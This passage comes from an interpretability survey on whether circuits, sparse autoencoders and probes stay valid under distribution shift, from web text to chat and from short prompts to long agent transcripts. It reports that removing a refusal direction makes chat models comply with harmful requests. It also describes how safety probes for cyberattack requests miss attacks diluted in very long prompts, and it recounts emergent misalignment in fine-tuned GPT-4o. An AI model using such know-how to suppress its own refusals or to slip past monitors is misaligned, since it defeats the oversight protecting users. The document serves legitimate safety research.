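The bootstrap result must come from the method, since the redrawn datasets contain no new prompts on which the network could behave differently. Méloux and colleagues traced part of the problem to how much an edge's importance varies between prompts. Even when they measured each edge's effect exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When a search keeps only the top edges, small differences in score then lead to different circuits.

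Many of these circuits matched the full model poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings, and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. In a circuit of seven edges, swapping one edge lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75. The low overlap is therefore a good reason to distrust these circuits, but weaker evidence about how stable a more faithful circuit would be. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting stability over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

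In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher separated this noise from differences between templates. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by an average gradient. Their variant, CEAP, moves from the corrupted input to the clean one in small steps and multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step. Within a template, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable.

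They then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups.

Such a split would be unsurprising, because the templates put the noun that determines the verb in different places. In "The books that the author", that noun is the last word, so its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The author next to the books", the model has to get the number from an earlier position, despite a later noun with a different number. Both are examples of subject–verb agreement, but a transformer could hardly use the same connections for both.

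Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are endless. That doesn't follow, since many templates can share a circuit, and here 30 templates produced only two groups. Still, relying on a circuit found on one prompt is risky in practice. When they patched one such circuit, which should have encouraged plural verbs, the model shifted towards singular verbs on another prompt.

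They also tested whether Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount for one of the tasks. The increased overlap may simply be because each part of a sparser model serves more purposes.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranks all the edges by importance and compares the rankings, which avoids a cut-off between edges inside and outside a circuit. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Sun grouped combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This produced about five groups, including one for numbers of equal length, one where the first is longer and one where the second is longer. Accuracy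 also changed with the order of the numbers, in some cases by more than 20%, although $a+b$ equals $b+a$.

The number of groups depends partly on the chosen threshold. At 0.4 there is only one group, and near 1 every combination is its own group. Sun also took the replacement activations from the same combination of lengths as the prompts, so both parts of the reference distribution changed together. Some of the differences in ranking could therefore come from the replacements.

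A second experiment is easier to interpret because it has a clear right answer. In a logical expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False", adding parentheses never changes the result. When Sun added them, the accuracy of phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, fell by 40%, and different edges became important. This model does seem to treat the two forms differently.

### The IOI circuit when both names repeat

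A circuit can also score badly on new prompts even though the network still uses the same heads. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a sentence to IOI prompts so that both names occur twice, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy. John bought flowers for". In the standard account, the network discards repeated names and outputs the remaining one, which would leave no name to output here.

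GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary". The table gives logit differences for the full model and for the original circuit, along with the circuit's share.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does better than the model because the test removes paths that the full model keeps. In ordinary prompts only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes the paths from the second "John" into the duplicate token heads but not the matching paths from a second "Mary". Mean ablation cuts the "Mary" paths on the new prompts too, so the ablated network detects only that "John" repeats and suppresses only "John", which happens to be right. In the full model, some of the heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

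Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits on the new prompts. All 26 heads were still important, and restoring the paths from the repeated "Mary" brought the score to 77% with two occurrences and 79% with three. The old circuit's 110 edges made up 92% of the edges in the first new circuit and 85% in the second, partly because the procedure built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one. Their search of all the model's heads is better evidence of reuse, since it found no new name movers or inhibition heads.

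The list of heads was still correct on the new prompts, but the listed connections between them were incomplete, and the three-step description of what the heads do was wrong.

### Overfitting or different mechanisms

Results like these have two possible explanations. The discovery method may overfit, so that the circuit reflects incidental features of the prompts used to find it. Or the network may use different parts on different inputs, in which case the method is right to return different circuits. Either could produce low overlap between circuits or a bad score on new prompts.

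An experiment on two templates, A and B, could separate them.

1. Split the prompts for each template in half and find a circuit on each half, with the same number of prompts, circuit size and kind of replacement. The overlap between the two circuits for A shows how much the method varies by itself. Only a clearly lower overlap between A and B needs another explanation.
2. Score each circuit on the other template. If A's circuit does as well on B as B's own circuit does, the method has probably made an arbitrary choice between equivalent circuits.
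3. If it does worse, return to the full network and ablate only the edges that are in A's circuit but not in B's. Measure the damage on both templates, then do the same with the edges that are only in B's circuit.

If removing the edges found only on template A hurts performance only on A, and removing those found only on template B hurts performance only on B, the network depends on different parts for the two templates. If neither removal hurts performance, the extra edges were probably artifacts of the data. If removing the edges found only on A also hurts performance on B, the circuit found on B was incomplete.

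Backup heads can hide the effect of ablating a component, so a null result means little until the researcher repeats the ablation with the likely backups also switched off. Even when the model uses the same components on both datasets, they may encode information differently. To test this, a researcher can patch the activation that represents a singular subject from a prompt in dataset A into a prompt in dataset B and see whether the verb changes.

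Both readings are probably right about some of the published cases. The bootstrap results of Méloux and colleagues come from noise in the method. The agreement circuits have passed something like the first step, because they overlap within each group and hardly at all between groups. The likely role of the noun's position also makes different mechanisms plausible. The IOI circuit is incomplete, because the paths from a second "Mary" matter only when "Mary" repeats, and the original prompts did not include that case.

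### Certified Circuits

If the trouble is sensitivity to a few examples in the fitting data, there is now a method with a guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing discovery method many times, usually 1,000, on random parts of the fitting set. Each run deletes every example with probability $p$. A component goes into the certified circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, and stays out if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains, which in practice also leaves the component out. (Statistical bounds allow for the limited number of runs.)

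The guarantee covers any change of up to $r$ examples, where a change can be an insertion, a deletion or a substitution:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

If someone changes $r$ examples, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, and discovery then works on the same data as before the change. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If the share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\frac12$, which means $p^r\ge1.5-\tau$. Taking logarithms gives the formula. With $\tau=0.9$ and $p=0.9$, the ratio is $\log0.6/\log0.9\approx4.85$, so the radius is 4 edits, but each run uses only about a tenth of the data. The default settings for image models, $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, give a radius of 1.

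Anani and colleagues say that the decision for every certified component is guaranteed not to change, but their formula ensures only that most runs will still make the same decision. Suppose a discovery method includes some edge unless the data contain a certain kind of prompt, and the fitting set has none. Every run includes the edge. If someone inserts two such prompts, only the runs that delete both will include it, or 81% of runs ($0.9^2$). That is still a majority, but it is below the 90% threshold, so the method would abstain. An edge can therefore drop out of the circuit within four edits, though it can't go from certified in to certified out.

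A change of distribution can also involve far more than four edits. Replacing 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 user questions counts as up to 1,000 edits, and the largest radius the paper reports is 59. The certificate also doesn't measure faithfulness, even on the fitting set, because a discovery method that ignored its data and always returned the same wrong circuit would get unanimous votes.

The method's gains on shifted data were therefore found by experiment and are not guaranteed by the certificate, and they often measure something other than faithfulness. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, the researchers found a circuit for each of 100 classes, set everything outside it to zero, and measured how often the remaining network recognised images of that class. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits averaged 95% and standard circuits 83%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of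 photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the certified circuits averaged 94% and standard circuits 60%, while the full network scored only 7%.

A faithful circuit would have made the same mistakes as the full network. The test for the crocodile circuit uses only pictures of crocodiles, so a network that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The high scores are not evidence that the circuit explains what the full network does with these photographs. They may mean, as the researchers argue, that certification keeps the parts that respond to the class and removes distractions.

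The results for GPT-2 small are mixed in the same way. On shifted prompts from a harder version of IOI, the full model was right 79% of the time, the standard circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%, so the certified circuit was furthest from the model's accuracy. On the later-year task, the certified circuit improved on the standard one. All three scored 100% on shifted prompts, but the certified circuit used only 0.8% of the edges, compared with 4% for the standard circuit.

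### Mechanisms that predict errors

The best evidence that mechanisms carry over comes from predicting when a model will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including IOI, deciding whether a price lies within a range, and multiple-choice exam questions. They used DAS, which trains a direction for patching, to locate the variables the model uses on ordinary prompts. In IOI, one variable records whether the right name is the first or the second.

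They then changed the prompts in ten ways, for example by adding typing errors, rewording templates or using names from another language. To predict whether the model's answer to a changed prompt was right, they copied the variable's activation from that prompt into several ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the changed prompt's answer is the first name, each ordinary prompt should produce its own first name. The more often the outputs changed as the explanation predicts, the more likely they judged the model's answer to the changed prompt to be right.

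They scored these predictions by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method did best on eight of the ten kinds of change and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. For IOI prompts with names from another language, it scored 0.997, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.767.

The price task shows why the choice of variable matters. On the original prompts, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted correctness better than the causal method (0.955 against 0.907). When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.627 and the causal method only to 0.856. The probe had evidently picked up signals that correlated with correct answers on the original prompts but had little to do with how the model reached them.

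The score of 0.997 also suggests that the model used the same mechanism when it succeeded on the changed IOI prompts, and made errors when that mechanism broke down. If it had often solved these prompts another way, many correct answers would have failed the check and the score would have been lower.

The method works less well when researchers know only part of the mechanism. On the exam questions, Huang and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage over the model's confidence, probably because questions about law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format. All ten changes also kept the task the same. A user's message to a chatbot doesn't come with a known task or a list of the variables needed to solve it, so there is no obvious way to begin this kind of check.

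## From web text to chat

Researchers can run a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on any conversation without first naming a task or its variables. But they have usually trained their SAEs on the activations that a base model, which has learned only to continue documents, produces on web text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Anyone who uses the base model's SAE to study the assistant therefore changes the model's weights, the format of the inputs and their topics all at once.

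With new weights, the same sentence produces different activations. If the extra training moved the direction that represented a concept, or created a new one, the SAE can only reconstruct the concept from features learned for other things, or omit it. The model may also keep a direction but use it on different inputs. The SAE then reconstructs the activations as well as before, but the feature's label is out of date.

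The format differs because a chat template puts special marker tokens around each turn, which ordinary web pages don't contain. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, features related to refusing harmful requests were most active on the markers at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. An SAE trained only on plain web text was never trained to reconstruct the activations at those positions.

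The topics matter because an SAE has a fixed number of features, and training allocates them to whatever lowers the average error most. Suppose that omitting the feature for some concept would leave an extra 20% of the variance unexplained on the tokens where the concept matters, and that these are one in 100,000 tokens of web text. The average unexplained variance would rise by only 0.0002 percentage points, so a feature for something more common would reduce the error more. If the concept came up on one in 500 tokens of chat, the density ratio would be 200 and the average would rise by 0.04 points. That is a much stronger reason to learn the feature, but the rise would still be too small to notice in an average. Researchers scoring the SAE on chat would therefore miss the gap too, unless they looked separately at the tokens where the concept matters.

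### Changed weights on the same text

Researchers can test the effect of the weights alone by keeping the text fixed. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used an SAE made for base Gemma 2 2B from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). They spliced its reconstructions into both the base model and the chat version. On 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, this increased the base model's loss by 0.8631 and the chat model's by 0.8860, a difference of less than 3%.

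The SAE transferred well, but it approximated both models only roughly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so an increase of 0.8631 multiplies that probability by about 0.42 on (geometric) average, and an increase of 0.8860 multiplies it by about 0.41. The test also contained no conversations.

SAEs can still work after cruder changes to the weights. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to zero. The original SAEs still worked on the modified models, though usually a little worse than new ones. On one layer's attention outputs, the original SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the new one, scoring 0.852 compared with 0.824.

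The depth of the layer may matter more. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In the instruction-tuned version, SAEs from the base model had nearly the same effects as those made for the tuned model at every layer tested except the deepest. The comparison included the model's loss while it responded to instructions, so it is better evidence about assistants than a test on web pages, although few assistants are diffusion models.

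### The refusal direction in Qwen

Refusal is a useful test of SAEs because researchers already know roughly what they should find. Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

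In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for this direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 features, using 400 million tokens from the Pile for one and 400 million from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, for the other. They wrapped each Pile passage in Qwen's chat template as if a user had sent it. Both SAEs were therefore trained on the chat model's activations on text with chat markers, and only the contents of the turns differed.

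Standard measurements showed a modest difference between them:

| SAE trained on | Scored on | Variance explained | Loss added | Loss recovered | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS chats | LMSYS chats | 81.16% | 0.390 | 96.18% | 57 |
| Pile | LMSYS chats | 75.42% | 0.502 | 95.07% | 75 |
| LMSYS chats | Pile | 74.15% | 0.616 | 93.66% | 71 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.81% | 0.280 | 97.11% | 63 |

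Each SAE did best on its own kind of text, but on chat the Pile SAE recovered only about one percentage point less of the loss than the chat SAE. The difference was much larger when Kissane and colleagues approximated the refusal direction by a weighted sum of each SAE's most relevant features. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

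The features also differed in meaning. Of the three most important features in the chat SAE, two were active on the markers after harmful requests and the third on the markers after harmless ones. The top feature in the Pile SAE was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE feature closest to the refusal direction responded to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb", wherever they occurred. The researchers also removed one direction at a time from the model and tested it on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction of the chat SAE's best feature suppressed refusals more effectively than removing that of the Pile SAE's best, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

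Their explanation is that the Pile has plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with about 32,000 features learns only the more common concept. A wider SAE might have learned both concepts from the same text.

They also trained two SAEs on the base version of Qwen, one for each dataset. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model for this concept. But they tested only one small model and trained one SAE per combination, so we don't know how much the results would vary with another random seed.

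### The same direction in Gemma

The base SAEs for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did for Qwen. Yeo and colleagues took Gemma Scope SAEs for five layers and trained them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M. This raised the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and true refusal directions from 0.86 to 0.98. The share of the true direction's squared length outside the reconstructed direction, $1-\cos^2\theta$, fell from 26% to 4%.

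A cosine of 0.86 is compatible with the failure in Qwen because this measure uses every active feature, and dozens of features can add up to nearly the right direction even if none of them is about refusal. That may satisfy someone who only wants to preserve the model's behaviour, but not someone who wants to use the features to find out why it refused.

Yeo and colleagues also measured how much the SAEs added to the loss on the model's own replies to everyday instructions. The base SAEs added between 0.125 and 0.179, depending on the layer, while the retrained ones added between 0.022 and 0.036. At each layer, the base SAE added about four to seven times as much as the retrained one. But the two looked almost equal when the results were expressed as loss recovered, at 98–99% for the base SAEs and 100% for the retrained ones. This percentage compares the SAE with setting the layer's activations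 to zero, which damages the model so badly that nearly any reconstruction looks good. If zeroing adds 10 to the loss, an SAE that adds 0.15 still recovers 98.5%.

On harmful prompts, the recovered loss of one base SAE reached 110%. The model predicted the prompts better with the SAE's reconstructions than without them (a loss of 5.365 against 5.646). That may be because chat training doesn't reward a model for predicting what users write, and a base SAE may undo some of that training's effects. Whatever the cause, the reconstructions raised the score by changing the model's predictions, which is a failure of faithfulness.

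Yeo and colleagues considered the extra loss on replies unimportant for their study because they selected features using prompts. Their main experiments used the base SAEs, and changing about 20 features per prompt could make the models comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. So a base SAE can contain features that control a safety behaviour in the chat model, even if it represents the behaviour less well than a chat SAE would.

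### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that base SAEs work on chat models because further training mostly reuses the base model's features, changing when they are active. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and tested them on the base model with web text, the base model with chat data, and the chat model with chat data. Moving from web text to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's weights added another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed little change in either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

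These figures suggest that the inputs matter more than the weights, though changing the order of the steps could change the split. The paper doesn't report results for the chat models on web text, the combination Farrell and colleagues tested. Moving to chat data changes turns and topics together, so the 5% can't be divided between them.

To look for drift directly, Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on identical web text and kept the 13–17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most (a cosine similarity below 0.9). The base SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured at least part of what had changed. The two sets of active features had a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5. The researchers take this as evidence that the chat model's new states are new combinations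 of old features. But selecting tokens whose activations are far apart lowers the error ratio, and the low Jaccard index could partly come from weak features crossing the activation threshold.

Their study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more informative. They ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. A weighted sum of the 64 features chosen with the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the 64 chosen with the base model.

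Removing the direction built from the chat model's features lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the direction built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-feature direction to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, while adding the base-feature direction caused them less than 5% of the time.

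So features that already existed in the base SAE help control refusal, even though most of them did not stand out on harmful requests in the base model. Someone who labelled them from the base model's activations could easily have missed their connection with refusal. One of the features that Yeo and colleagues linked to refusal in Llama has the automatic label "references to advertising and promotional content". We can't tell whether that label became outdated or was wrong from the start, but a search of the labels for "refusal" would miss the feature.

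The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that further training recombines old concepts instead of learning new ones. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for about a quarter of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2\approx0.26$). The other three quarters might be many more old features or something new. The comparison also changed both the weights and the format, because the researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its template and the base model's at a line break after the request.

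### Features that appear only in the chat model

A crosscoder is a more direct way to look for new concepts. It is an SAE trained on two models at once, with one list of features and a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction shrinks to zero in the base model but not in the chat model, the feature seems to belong to the chat model alone.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this sign is often misleading. The original training method penalises the length of each direction, so it can shrink a direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept a little. It can also give the chat model one feature for a concept while representing the same concept in the base model with several others. In a crosscoder for base and chat Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only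 features had one of these problems. A training method that instead limits how many features can be active in each batch of text mostly avoided these problems. Its chat-only features included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several triggers for refusal.

A crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now appears on different inputs, so these results don't rule out the drift account, though they seem to contradict it. Each feature has one activation per input, shared by both models. Suppose the base model uses some direction for warnings on medicine labels, and the chat model also uses it after dangerous requests. On those requests the direction is present only in the chat model, so the crosscoder may add a chat-only feature for it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

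They also measured how much of the difference between the models their crosscoder captured. They added the chat model's version of the features to the base model's activations and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. This closed 78% of the gap in output distributions over the first nine tokens they scored, but only 59% over whole replies. On whole replies, the part of the activation the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the reconstruction did. A study that examined only the first words of each reply would have overestimated how much of the difference the crosscoder captured.

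About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template markers. Using the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else did at least as well as adding the half of the examined features most specific to chat. An evaluation that leaves out the markers, or averages them with hundreds of ordinary tokens, would miss much of what makes the model an assistant.

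### A persona feature found in pretraining text

OpenAI reported the most impressive transfer to date. If developers fine-tune a model on bad advice in one narrow field, it may start to behave maliciously in others. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studied this with an SAE trained on the base GPT-4o model's activations on ordinary pretraining documents.

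They ran the SAE on conversations before and after the fine-tuning and ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose. They tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's direction to the model's activations. Adding the direction of one feature, which they call the toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. The change in this feature's activity separated all the misaligned models in their main comparison from the aligned ones.

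Here the label from web text was a useful guide to the feature's role in chat. On web pages, the feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as airmen joking about firing at mansions. In chat data, it was most active on offensive passages and jailbreaks, including a prompt for the assistant to play a career counsellor with no morals. Both fit a description like "speech by a bad character", although someone who had read only the web examples might not have thought of jailbreaks. The researchers read both kinds of example and tested the feature on the chat models, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the web label.

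This SAE may have succeeded where the Pile SAE for Qwen failed partly because it had 64 times as many features and was trained on about 340 times as many tokens, so it could represent much rarer concepts. Villains who speak in character are also common in fiction and news, whereas direct requests to an assistant for harmful help are not. And the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it. They caution that longer fine-tuning may change a model's representations more, which may make crosscoders necessary.

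### Which findings need rechecking

Newer SAE collections have begun to include chat data. The first Gemma Scope offered chat versions only for the 9B model. Its successor, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, has a chat version of every SAE for the Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe making these by further training the pretraining SAEs on Gemma's own replies to users' prompts. Their published evaluations use pretraining text unless otherwise specified, so users still have to measure how well the chat versions work on chat. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

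Other papers use instruction-tuned models but keep web text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models as more representative of deployment than SAEs for the base models, but trains them on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) likewise uses OpenWebText for its SAEs on three instruction-tuned models. Both setups match the deployed model's weights but not its inputs, and the results for Qwen 1.5 and in *Feature Drift* suggest that the inputs matter more.

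A general finding that a base SAE reconstructs activations fairly well will probably hold for the chat model, at least outside the deepest layers. Features for concepts common on the web and causal effects measured in the chat model during conversations are also likely to remain valid.

Labels need rechecking even when the reconstruction is good, because it can stay good while features become active on new inputs. A low-effort check is to run the chat model on transcripts and read the passages, including the template markers, where each important feature is most active. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines published labels across languages, scripts and rewordings, and a similar design could vary the chat template and the topic separately. Any alarm threshold also needs resetting, since a feature's usual strength may be very different on web pages and in conversations.

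Claims that a model lacks some feature are the least safe to carry over from web text to chat. Researchers who searched the Pile SAE for a refusal feature could have concluded that Qwen had no compact representation of refusal, although a single feature from the chat SAE was enough to suppress refusal. When a concept has known examples, researchers can test the SAE as Kissane and colleagues did, by computing a direction from the examples and counting how many features it takes to rebuild that direction. They can't run this test for a concept nobody has thought of, because they have no examples of it, and a low average error on chat would not show that the SAE had captured it.

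## From short prompts to long contexts and agents

A conversation can move away from the inputs on which researchers tested an explanation just by getting longer, even if its topic and format stay the same. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that earlier mechanistic work typically used prompts of 10–30 tokens. By contrast, the recorded runs of a coding agent (a model that reads files and executes commands by itself) in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) averaged about 65 turns and 54,000 tokens. Google's Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

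### What changes with length

Anything fitted on short passages has had no training data from late positions. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each position, so an SAE trained on 128-token passages reconstructs activations badly at later positions, whose vectors were absent from its training data. Most newer models encode the distance between tokens instead, which reduces the problem. But an activation at position 50,000 can still draw on far more preceding text than any activation in the SAE's training data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the toxic persona feature with an SAE trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens. That length hardly matters for their 44 brief test questions, but the average coding run is more than 50 times as long as those contexts.

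Attention also spreads over more tokens. A head converts its scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose an attention head scores one useful token 8 points above all the others, which score the same. After the softmax, that token's weight is 75% among 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% among a million. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention must eventually disperse like this in every head that attends to the whole input, if the vocabulary is finite. The main step is that if all $n$ scores lie between $m$ and $m+\delta$, the softmax numerator is at most $e^{m+\delta}$ and the denominator is at least $ne^m$, so no weight can exceed $e^\delta/n$. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces failures to find the right document among a million tokens to this dispersion,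 and studies corrections such as scaling up the scores as the input grows. Without a correction, "this head copies the name it attends to" could describe a head well on one sentence but be nearly uninformative on a long transcript, where the head attends to everything a little.

A rare feature also has more chances to fire. Suppose a detector for dangerous requests raises one false alarm per 100,000 tokens. A 1,000-token prompt triggers it with a probability of $1-(1-10^{-5})^{1000}\approx1\%$, or once in about a hundred prompts. A context of 1,000,000 tokens triggers it about ten times on average, and the chance of no false alarm at all is about one in 22,000. To get back to 1% per context, the detector would need a rate of one false alarm per 100 million tokens. (This assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster, since a log file that repeats an odd string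 could trigger the detector every time.)

Averaging the detector's scores over all tokens avoids these false alarms but can miss harmful requests in long prompts. If the 200 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score 0, the average is 2 in a 1,000-token prompt and about 0.002 in a 900,000-token one.

### Probes on million-token prompts

Both problems appeared when Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used short prompts to train most of these probes and to set every alarm threshold. They then tested the probes on long prompts, which they made by placing requests before, after or between collections of code from GitHub. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table compares five ways of combining token scores.

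| Probe | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 heads' highest scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

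The five probes look similar on short prompts, so someone choosing between them on short prompts alone could easily have picked one that misses nearly every long attack. The probe that adds up the highest scores instead fails by raising more false alarms on long prompts. The increase is as large as it would be if each long prompt gave the probe about 150 independent chances to make the mistake it makes on a short one.

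Averaging over ten tokens at a time works much better, because one odd token can't raise the average very far and code outside those ten tokens can't dilute it. Training the attention-weighted probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The activations evidently still contained the information the probe needed, but training on short prompts had taught it to combine them in a way that failed on long ones. Kramár and colleagues report errors at a single threshold for each probe, so their table doesn't show how much a separate threshold for long prompts would have helped.

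Models that read the text itself can have the same trouble. When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to classify the requests, it missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones.

### Sparse autoencoders beyond their training length

The results for SAEs are milder, but the tests also use much shorter inputs. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features per token had risen from 50 to 55. *Llama Scope* reports that the decline in performance levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but the test did not include longer inputs.

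A modest rise in average error doesn't show whether the features still mean the same thing. In September 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the overlap between the features active on different samples increased with the samples' length. One possible reason is that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. Another is that weak, spurious activations accumulate. A feature that fires by accident once in 10,000 tokens will almost certainly appear in each of two 100,000-token transcripts, even if the transcripts have nothing in common.

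The same team has since trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation, so that a long turn gets no more features than a short one. In one example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. The improvement persisted on turns 150 times as long as the average training turn. However, this result only concerns how well features describe a turn, and a single dangerous command in a long turn could disappear from the average, as an attack did in the Gemini probes.

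### Inputs that depend on the agent's own actions

A long document exists before the model reads it. An agent's transcript doesn't, because the agent writes part of it and its actions determine much of the rest. If it opens one file instead of another, the contents of that file become part of its next input. For a given task, the probability of a transcript with actions $a_t$ and tool outputs $o_t$ is

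$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,q(o_t\mid h_t,a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is everything in the context before step $t$, $\pi$ gives the network's probability of each action, and $q$ describes how the tools, websites and people around it respond. Ordinary conversations have this property too, since a user's second message depends on the first reply, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone else intervenes.

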